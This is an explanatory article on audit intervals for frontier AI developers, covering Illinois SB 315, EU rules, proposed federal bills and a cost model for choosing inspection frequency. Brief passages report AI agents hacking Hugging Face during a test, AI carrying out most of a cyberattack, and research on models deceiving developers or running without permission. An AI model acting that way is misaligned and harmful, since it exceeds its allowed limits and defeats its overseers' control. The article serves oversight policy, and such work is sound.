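# How Often AI Developers Should Be Audited, and When the Interval Could Be Lengthened

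## What an audit of an AI developer checks and why its timing matters

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside body with no stake in the result examines the company, using information the public cannot see. The developers discussed here, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, often called frontier systems. Many of them publish a safety framework, a document describing how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had one in May 2025. Outsiders can read these frameworks but have little means of telling whether the companies follow them.

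Audits are meant to supply that knowledge. The audit interval is the time between scheduled audits. If it is too long, a fault can go unnoticed outside the company for months. When audits are too frequent, auditors and safety staff spend their time on examinations that find nothing new.

### How an audit differs from other checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an audit of an AI developer would involve. Several of its 48 authors work at organisations that would carry out the audits, so they may have an interest in the paper's case for more auditing. The paper uses "assessment" to cover both evaluation (measuring or analysing something) and verification (confirming that a particular claim is true). It defines an audit as a systematic assessment of an organisation's activities, records and technology, and of its claims about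 them.

A model evaluation is much narrower than an audit. It tests what one AI model can do or how it behaves, and its results can be entirely accurate for that model but give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, a developer may tightly control its public chatbot while its engineers use an internal version with far broader permissions. Or the public service may have excellent security while the servers that store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are comparatively exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public service's safeguards.

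Some companies also run an internal audit, in which a team partly independent of the product teams checks their work. Brundage and colleagues consider this too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. In a government inspection, a public authority examines the company under legal powers. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test models before release, and developers have fixed problems that those tests exposed, but the institutes evaluate the models and do not inspect the company. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the examining under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. They concede that a purely private system would be inadequate. The value of a private audit then depends heavily on the auditor's independence, which is a matter for regulators.

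### Following the framework, and having a good one

A compliance audit checks whether the company does what its safety framework or the law requires. An adequacy review checks whether the framework, if fully followed, would keep risk low enough. Homewood and colleagues draw this distinction and cover only compliance. They prefer the word "review" for voluntary checks because "audit" usually implies a legal obligation, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.

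Suppose a framework requires the company to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the test consists of questions about pathogens. A company that runs the test on every model will pass a compliance audit. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses this problem to illustrate what outside reviewers should look for.

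Compliance and adequacy can also fail at different times. Compliance fails when staff stop following a procedure, but the procedure can become inadequate while everyone still follows it, because the next model can do something the company did not foresee when it wrote its framework. Compliance audits are also limited because existing regulations, as Brundage and colleagues observe, mostly require companies to have some kind of safety policy and set few substantive standards for it. The auditor may therefore be holding a company to a standard that the company wrote for itself, which is easy to meet if it is vague.

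### The steps of an audit

In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The review was far smaller than an audit of a whole company, but it followed most of the same steps.

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope. METR examined a single claim, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. A full audit would cover far more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine models, computing hardware and governance together, and to consider risks from deliberate misuse to users' emotional dependence on AI. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit, because a company can technically meet a narrow scope while leaving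 the serious risks unexamined.

Auditors also need access to information. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR also drew on what it had learned in an earlier one. Homewood and colleagues sort sources by depth, from organisation charts through internal reports and staff interviews to monitoring systems and code. Deeper access carries a security risk. In one case they cite, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach sensitive banking data at Capital One. To reduce the risk, companies can log what auditors read or confine the most sensitive documents to a secure room. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

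An auditor may gather evidence by rerunning the company's own tests, reading the records of release decisions, interviewing staff and confirming that the model being examined is the one customers use. In a compliance audit, it helps to turn the framework into a list of controls and check each one. METR mostly scrutinised evidence Anthropic had presented, in particular a survey of how its staff used the model.

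Strictly, a finding is an auditor's record of a failure to meet a requirement, but METR's findings were criticisms of an argument. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim, but agreed with the claim because evidence that appeared after the model's release supported it. Before an auditor settles its findings, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards to stop it from using that chance to soften the conclusions.

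The audit report sets out the audit's scope, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the degree of confidence, and recommendations. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text to the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary to the public.

The last step is correction. METR published two versions of its review, one judging the section as it first received it and another accounting for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It said it would publish a third if the final changes affected its opinion. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of responses to a compliance failure. The company may carry on with its plans regardless, or delay certain steps in developing or releasing a model until it complies in key areas or in all of them.

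### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits with the same scope can deserve very different degrees of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much each can be trusted.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor works from | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents, and company statements taken largely at face value | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice |
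| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Direct evidence, including logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

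They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and that the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. Only AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote in January 2026. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Third-party assessment in 2026

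Brundage and colleagues judged that frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, worked under confidential contracts and produced one-off snapshots. METR is one of the most active assessors, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models since March 2023, twelve of them in partnership with a developer, but only two broader risk assessment exercises.

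The earlier of those exercises, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and whether those agents could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It assessed companies rather than individual models. But its terms were weak, because any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR acknowledged that needing good working relationships with the companies had influenced how it designed the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions.

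Apart from the audit duty in Illinois law, outside examination of AI developers still depends largely on terms that each developer negotiates. Those terms began to diverge in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic started giving a METR team access much like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company computers and office space. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish anything.

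OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is to work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on several grounds, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so its headline deserves some caution. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also found that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September.

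### Why the conclusions of an audit age

An auditor can only describe a company as it was during the examination. Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, covered the period up to 15 July. METR's reviews of two sections of the report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, the second just over sixteen weeks after that period ended. METR had published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, before either review appeared.

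An audit's conclusions can go out of date when a company releases a new model, but a company can also change its risks without releasing one. It can give an existing model a new tool, loosen a filter, alter the hidden instructions that steer the model's answers, or lose the people who ran a safety procedure. Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that every audit report state the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the conclusions lapse when those conditions no longer hold. How to decide whether a change is material, meaning large enough to put the earlier conclusions in doubt, remains unsolved. Financial auditors have thresholds for this kind of judgement, but AI auditors have not yet agreed on any.

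Faults can also begin just after an auditor has left. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a gap in these filters that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. If an annual audit had examined the filters in April 2025, the next would have been due in April 2026, as the gap was closing, and the auditor would still have needed to think of checking contractors' chats. The time between the start of a fault and its discovery is called the detection delay, and it depends partly on the audit interval.

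There are three ways to time an audit. A calendar-based audit takes place at fixed intervals, regardless of what has happened since the last one. The more demanding schemes that Homewood and colleagues outline use a twelve-month interval. An event-triggered audit follows a specified event, such as a release or an incident. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and METR investigated in August, with six days on site, although no standing rule required OpenAI to invite the review. Continuous assessment has no gaps between visits. It can use automatic monitoring or an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer all the time.

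Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of each check to how quickly its subject changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep examination once or twice a year may be enough. Training runs, releases and incidents would each prompt a review. The behaviour of a live service can change from day to day, so they would monitor it automatically.

Outside testing has mostly followed the release schedule, so it misses much of what happens earlier. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version shortly before its public release. Apollo argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has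 taken steps to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the remedy it proposes. Its point about timing still holds, because a company can run a model internally for months before a release triggers a test.

An interval extension lets a developer wait longer for its next scheduled audit, on stated conditions. Extensions are appealing because audits are expensive and few organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, as the Frontier Model Forum reports. Auditing a company with a clean record therefore uses capacity that another company may need more. However, a clean record comes from past audits, and the company may since have replaced the models and safeguards that were audited. An extension changes only the date of the scheduled audit, so a new release or a serious incident could still lead to an earlier one.

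## Audit intervals in current AI laws and public commitments

The first American law to require outside audits of AI developers sets the interval at one year. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed it on 7 July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), and the audit requirement takes effect in 2028. California, New York and the European Union regulate the same companies but don't require such an audit. In Congress, two texts from the summer of 2026 would require outside examiners to report at least every six months.

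### The Illinois Act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Operations used for later fine-tuning count towards the total.

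Each of these companies must "annually retain a third party" to audit it, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. For example, if a company has already trained a frontier model and its revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and the requirement would apply from the start of April 2029.

No provision lets the audit interval vary. The Act gives the state agency that administers it, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, no power to order an earlier audit after an incident. Nor can anyone grant a longer wait to a company with a clean record. The legislators were more flexible about another duty in the same section. Every three months, a large developer must send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, but it may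 propose another "reasonable schedule" in writing. (Catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.)

The Act's annual requirement applies to hiring the auditor, and the Act sets no deadline for the audit report. A developer could therefore hire an auditor in January 2028 and receive the report well into 2029. The Act also does not define "annually". If it means once in each calendar year, a developer could hire one auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, almost two years apart. The Attorney General might well reject that reading, but the text does not rule it out.

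The first round of audits may also have little to examine. Illinois's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028 too, so an auditor who starts that month will find almost no record of compliance with it. But most large developers should have older records, because California has required similar frameworks since January 2026.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a broken promise in the framework counts as a failure to comply with the law. The audit does not have to cover the rule that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is in a different section. The auditor also does not have to review whether the framework is adequate.

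The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report also names the auditors and explains their methods and how they handled conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

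Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The auditor sees unredacted material, although the developer can forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

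Between audits, the state relies on what developers tell it. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents, but none of these events leads to an audit.

The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company with revenue just above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level would cost at least about that much, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Publication may be a stronger incentive, since anyone could see that a report was missing.

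The interval could still change through federal law. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule requires independent audits under terms "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in the Act. A six-month federal interval would presumably qualify, but one of two or three years would be hard to defend as equivalent. The agency must also report to the legislature each January from 2029 and can recommend changes to the Act, though it will have seen at most one round of audits by January 2029.

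### Where the annual figure came from

Illinois took its interval and much of its wording from California. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost regardless of where people would use them, and he did not give the audit interval as his objection.

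California's legislature tried again in 2025 with SB 53. A draft from that summer also required yearly audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before Newsom signed the bill. The enacted law requires a framework, transparency reports and incident reports. Large developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins points out that companies describe their own policies under this provision and are not required to be audited.

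New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law, and the firm's comparison of the three state laws lists no audit requirement for it. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and to renew their registration every two years.

Across the three bills that included an audit requirement, the start date moved from 2026 to 2030 and then to 2028, while the interval stayed at twelve months. The Illinois Act gives no reason for that interval, but it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where companies close their accounts once a year. The interval may plausibly have come from accounting too, although AI models have no natural year-end.

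### European rules

The European Union requires yearly audits of large online platforms, but for AI developers it has the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

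The Code sets two regular intervals, both for work that signatories do themselves. A signatory must assess its safety framework at least every twelve months, checking whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff are following it. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated model report at least every six months. The report explains why the signatory considers the model's risks acceptable. The signatory can skip an update if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

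Events can bring both deadlines forward. The framework assessment is due sooner if the company has reason to believe that the framework, or its compliance with it, has been seriously undermined. An update to the model report is due early if something undermines the case for accepting the risks, such as new abilities gained through further training or new tools, new ways customers are using the model, or a serious incident. If the company plans the change itself, it should update the report before making the change.

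As part of the model evaluation, signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to running their own tests, unless they searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any. They are also exempt if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests and have no known differences that would raise its risks.

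That exemption is the closest current AI rules come to rewarding low risk. Unlike an interval extension, it depends on a comparison between two models, so a developer cannot earn it through years of good conduct. It is also of little use to frontier developers, because a company's next flagship model will usually score higher than the last one.

The platform rules are closer to the Illinois model. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or includes comments, the company has one month after receiving the recommendations to set out how it will carry them out or why it will not. Illinois asks its auditors for recommendations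 but gives developers no deadline for responding.

The European audit schedule is also less rigid. Platforms must be audited at least once a year but can be audited more often, and after certain infringements a platform must commit to an extra independent audit of its remedies. An auditor cannot serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

The first round of these audits covered a period that began in August 2023. Platforms published the reports in November 2024, so some of the conduct described was about fifteen months old. If a fault began early in that period and no other check caught it, the public might not have learned of it for over a year, even though the companies had met the annual requirement.

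### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and leaders of the largest American AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes external auditors. These commitments are voluntary.

Since then, METR has started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed its agreements with assessors. The timing of these checks depends on how long the evaluator stays and how soon it can publish. Apollo Research's placement at OpenAI lasts four months, a third of the 12-month audit interval in Illinois, and the continuous check ends if OpenAI does not renew the placement. No law requires either company to continue these checks.

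The White House accord covers more companies. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), its signatories include Elon Musk of xAI and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord allows for later regulation but relies mainly on voluntary measures, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

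*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force (for "super intelligence") set a deadline for the accord, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If they meet that deadline, they will have auditors a full year before the Illinois duty begins. But hiring an auditor does not determine when the first report is due or how often others will follow. Without a set interval, a company could keep its promise with a single audit.

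Some advocates consider a voluntary arrangement too weak for models that change this quickly. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. Her organisation has a stake in a larger role for auditors, but companies can indeed stop taking part in a voluntary accord.

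### Federal bills that would set an interval

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require large developers to be audited every six months by an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence. That interval is shorter than in any enacted AI law. Each audit would cover compliance and whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold as Illinois.

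The draft would allow the audit interval to be shortened but not lengthened. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would issue the licences, would write criteria for requiring more frequent audits and for putting a developer under continuous oversight. It could also order an extra audit, for example after a critical safety incident. One clause allows the Center to require audits "more frequently than once every 12 months", which adds nothing because the normal interval is already six months. The clause may be left over from an earlier version with a yearly audit.

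Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would split the duty in two. It was introduced in the House on 23 July and referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also need a licensed verification organisation to continually assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

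For that second group, the verification organisation would choose how often to report, based on the nature and severity of the developer's risks and how they were evolving, but it would have to report at least every six months. The longest permitted interval for an adequacy report would therefore be half that for a compliance audit. A shorter limit makes sense because a single new model can undermine adequacy.

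Whether an outside organisation would choose a suitable frequency depends on its incentives. The developer selects its own assessor, so an organisation that reports too often might lose the client. But the federal regulator would have to revoke the organisation's licence if models it had verified were found to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. The bill largely protects verification organisations from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the risk of losing their licences would be their main incentive to report often enough.

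Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation would also have to submit a supplemental report within seven days of determining that new information, new model capabilities or a material change had invalidated its earlier finding of adequate safeguards. The developer would then have seven days to describe its response, and the organisation another seven to judge whether it was adequate. The regulator, a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, could order an assessment at any time after an incident or a substantial modification.

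Even if the bill passed soon, the first adequacy reports would take a while to appear. The regulator would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. It would then have to license a verification organisation with the capacity to take on a developer, and developers would have up to a year from that point to hire one. Compliance audits could begin sooner, within a year of enactment.

The July version would also have affected Illinois. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets of a clause that would stop states from imposing their own duties on third-party auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. If Congress had passed that version quickly, the federal yearly audit could have replaced the Illinois one before the first Illinois audit. A company with high revenue and modest AI spending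 might then have faced no yearly audit, because the federal threshold counts spending as well as revenue.

OpenAI backed the bill, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Trahan has since been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

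Other proposals tie outside checks to a model's release or do not specify an interval. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to review a powerful model before its first release and again after a substantial modification. The review would cover the model, not the company. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, according to Hashim and colleagues. Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill under which registered outside evaluators would review developers "regularly", in the words of Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

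None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that Congress does not pass before its current session ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but predicts that divided government will leave their scope and timing uncertain.

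### The intervals compared

| Instrument | Interval | What can prompt an extra check | Legal force | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit | No event triggers an audit | Binding | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 1047 | Yearly compliance audit | Not applicable | Vetoed in 2024 | Planned for January 2026 |
| California SB 53, draft of 2025 | Yearly audit | Not applicable | Audit dropped before enactment | Planned for 2030 |
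| California SB 53, as enacted | No audit | No event triggers an audit | Binding | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit | No event triggers an audit | Binding | 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Company's own framework assessment at least yearly; model report at least every six months for top models | Material change, serious incident; external tests of new models unless exempt | Voluntary, supporting binding duties | Published July 2025 |
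| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Independent audit of large platforms at least yearly | Certain infringements | Binding | First reports published November 2024 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuous while the placement lasts; four months for Apollo at OpenAI | Not applicable | Voluntary | October and November 2026 |
| White House accord | None reported | None reported | Voluntary | Auditors to be hired by 31 December 2026 |
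| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Audit every six months, or more often | Incident, substantial modification, lapse of an earlier finding | Discussion draft | Within a year of enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Yearly compliance audit; adequacy report at least every six months for the largest developers | Incident, substantial modification, lapse of an earlier finding | Bill, under revision | Audit within a year of enactment; adequacy assessment within a year of the first suitable licence |
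| American AI Security Act | No regular interval | Release or substantial modification | Bill | After enactment |

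## How to work out a suitable interval

Engineers have a method for choosing how often to inspect equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone looks. It balances the cost of inspections against the harm a fault does before anyone finds it. Rodrigues Dias (2006), in *New Approximate Solutions per Unit of Time for Periodically Checked Systems*, traces the problem to a 1963 paper by Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, and suggests uses ranging from nuclear systems to forest fires and epidemics. The method also works for audits of AI developers, although nobody yet knows most of the numbers it requires.

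### The average detection delay

Suppose an auditor visits at a fixed interval, T, and finds every fault present at each visit. A fault can then go undetected for up to T, depending on how soon after a visit it starts. If faults are equally likely to start at any time, the average detection delay is T/2, which is six months with yearly audits.

The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same result for failures spread evenly between checks. Other patterns shift the average a little. Rodrigues Dias worked through examples in which failures are most likely soon after a repair and become rarer later, and found that half the interval underestimated the average delay by up to 16%. An AI developer could fit this pattern if its staff became less careful once the auditor had left.

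Real auditors also miss things. Let p be the probability that an audit finds a fault that is there to find. On average it takes 1/p audits to catch the fault, so the fault survives 1/p − 1 audits, and each of these adds a full interval to the delay:

average detection delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If each yearly audit finds only half of the existing faults, a fault goes undetected for 18 months on average, compared with six months if audits found every fault. Three audits in a row miss one fault in eight, which therefore goes undetected for more than two years.

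This formula assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault, which is not always true. For example, an auditor who didn't think to check Anthropic's contractor chats one year might not think of it the next year either. If every audit leaves out the same area, p is zero for faults in that area, and no interval is short enough to catch them. A wider scope or a new auditor would then help more than an extra audit.

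### Weighing the delay against the cost of audits

A shorter interval reduces the delay but requires more audits. To find the best balance, let c be the cost of one audit, r the number of faults that start each year, and h the harm that a fault does for each year it goes undetected. If T is in years, the yearly cost is about

c/T + r × h × T(1/p − 1/2)

The first part is the cost of auditing, which falls as the interval gets longer. The second part is the harm from undetected faults, which rises. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, and this happens when

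T = √( c / (r × h × (1/p − 1/2)) )

If the auditor misses nothing, this matches a 1979 approximation by the engineers Nakagawa and Yasui, which Rodrigues Dias refines. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution to a harder version of the problem, in which inspections take time and can miss faults.

In an invented example, a developer pays $2 million for each audit, one serious fault starts every two years on average (r = 0.5), and an undetected fault does $16 million of harm per year. The best interval is about 8.5 months if audits find every fault, and about 4.9 months if they find only half.

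| Interval | Yearly cost if audits find every fault | Yearly cost if audits find half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $9.0 million | $11.0 million |
| 4.9 months | $6.5 million | $9.8 million |
| 6 months | $6.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 8.5 months | $5.7 million | $11.3 million |
| 12 months | $6.0 million | $14.0 million |
| 24 months | $9.0 million | $25.0 million |

The total cost changes little near the best interval. With a perfect auditor, six-month and twelve-month intervals cost the same, only 6% more than the minimum. Similarly, in one of Rodrigues Dias's examples, an interval 13.6% longer than the best one raised costs by just 0.6%. A regulator therefore doesn't need to find the best interval exactly. But if the auditor finds only half of the faults, a twelve-month interval costs $4 million a year more than a six-month one, so a regulator who didn't know how good the auditors were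 would do better to choose six months in this example.

Better audits can be worth more than frequent ones. Under this formula, an auditor who finds every fault is worth up to three times the fee of one who finds half. At $6 million per audit, the more thorough auditor would visit about every 15 months, and the total yearly cost would be $9.8 million, the same as if the less thorough auditor visited every 4.9 months.

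The formula also leaves out the time between the audit and the repair, when the fault is still doing harm. For the invented developer, each month of that wait costs about $670,000 a year, whatever the interval. With a perfect auditor, shortening the wait by one month would save about twice as much as moving from a twelve-month interval to the ideal 8.5 months. Illinois's lack of a deadline for the audit report is therefore more serious than it might appear.

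### What a lower fault rate is worth

Because of the square root, the best interval grows more slowly than safety improves. If the invented developer halves its fault rate, to one fault every four years, the best interval grows by a factor of only 1.41, from 8.5 months to 12. To justify doubling the interval to 17 months, the developer would have to cut its fault rate by three quarters, to one fault every eight years.

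Confirming such an improvement would take a long time. If faults start at random, a company that averages one every two years still has a 37% chance of having none in any given two-year period.

A regulator can also work backwards from an interval to the risk that would justify it. Suppose an audit at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level costs $1 million and finds every fault. If one fault starts every two years, a twelve-month interval is best when an undetected fault does $4 million of harm per year. That equals the expected harm from a 1-in-250 yearly chance of an incident that does $1 billion of damage, the Illinois threshold for a catastrophe. Anyone who believes the chance or the likely damage is greater should want a shorter interval.

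### Where the calculation becomes unreliable

A fault in a safeguard may do no harm until someone exploits it, and then do an enormous amount. To estimate h, a regulator would have to multiply a very small probability by a very large loss. Suppose an undetected fault at the invented developer carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion loss. With perfect audits, the best interval is 3.4 months. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the best interval is 10.7 months. Nobody has enough evidence about AI catastrophes to say which probability is closer to the truth.

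The calculation also treats a rare disaster as equivalent to a steady series of small losses with the same average. That may be reasonable for an insurer, but some disasters are irreversible. A regulator worried about those might want to limit the longest possible delay instead of the average. Even with a perfect auditor, the longest delay is the whole interval, which is twice the average.

The fault rate is uncertain too, because few audits have taken place and a company's next models may fail in new ways. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax schedule for cases where the probability of failure is unknown, which keeps the worst-case loss as low as possible. The regulator then doesn't have to guess the fault rate, but must still estimate the harm from an undetected fault, which for AI is at least as hard as estimating the fault rate.

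Finally, audits can prevent faults as well as find them. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. If the fault rate falls when audits become more frequent, the best interval is shorter than the formula gives. Field studies in other industries have tried to measure how inspection frequency affects behaviour.

### Twelve months compared with the pace of AI

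The formula uses fixed values for the fault rate and the harm, but an AI developer can change a great deal in a year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from 2024 and early 2025 that a major model came out about every 110 days and that training compute doubled about every six months. At those rates, there would be three major releases and a fourfold increase in training compute between yearly audits.

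Those estimates predate the models of 2026, but new models were still replacing old ones quickly that year. METR's May review of Anthropic covered Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Opus 5.5 was out by late September. If audits had been held every May, auditors would not have examined the newer model until the following spring, unless its release had triggered an earlier audit.

Training compute is only a rough guide to risk, since a developer can also protect a more capable model better. But if the harm from an undetected fault did grow as fast as compute, it would quadruple in a year, and the regulator would have to halve the interval between audits to keep it at the best length.

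Companies and threats also change quickly. Gomez and colleagues point out that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that new teams can depart from established procedures long before the next audit. They describe how the use of Anthropic's models in cyberattacks changed within three months. In August 2025, the company reported attacks that people still directed closely. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation.

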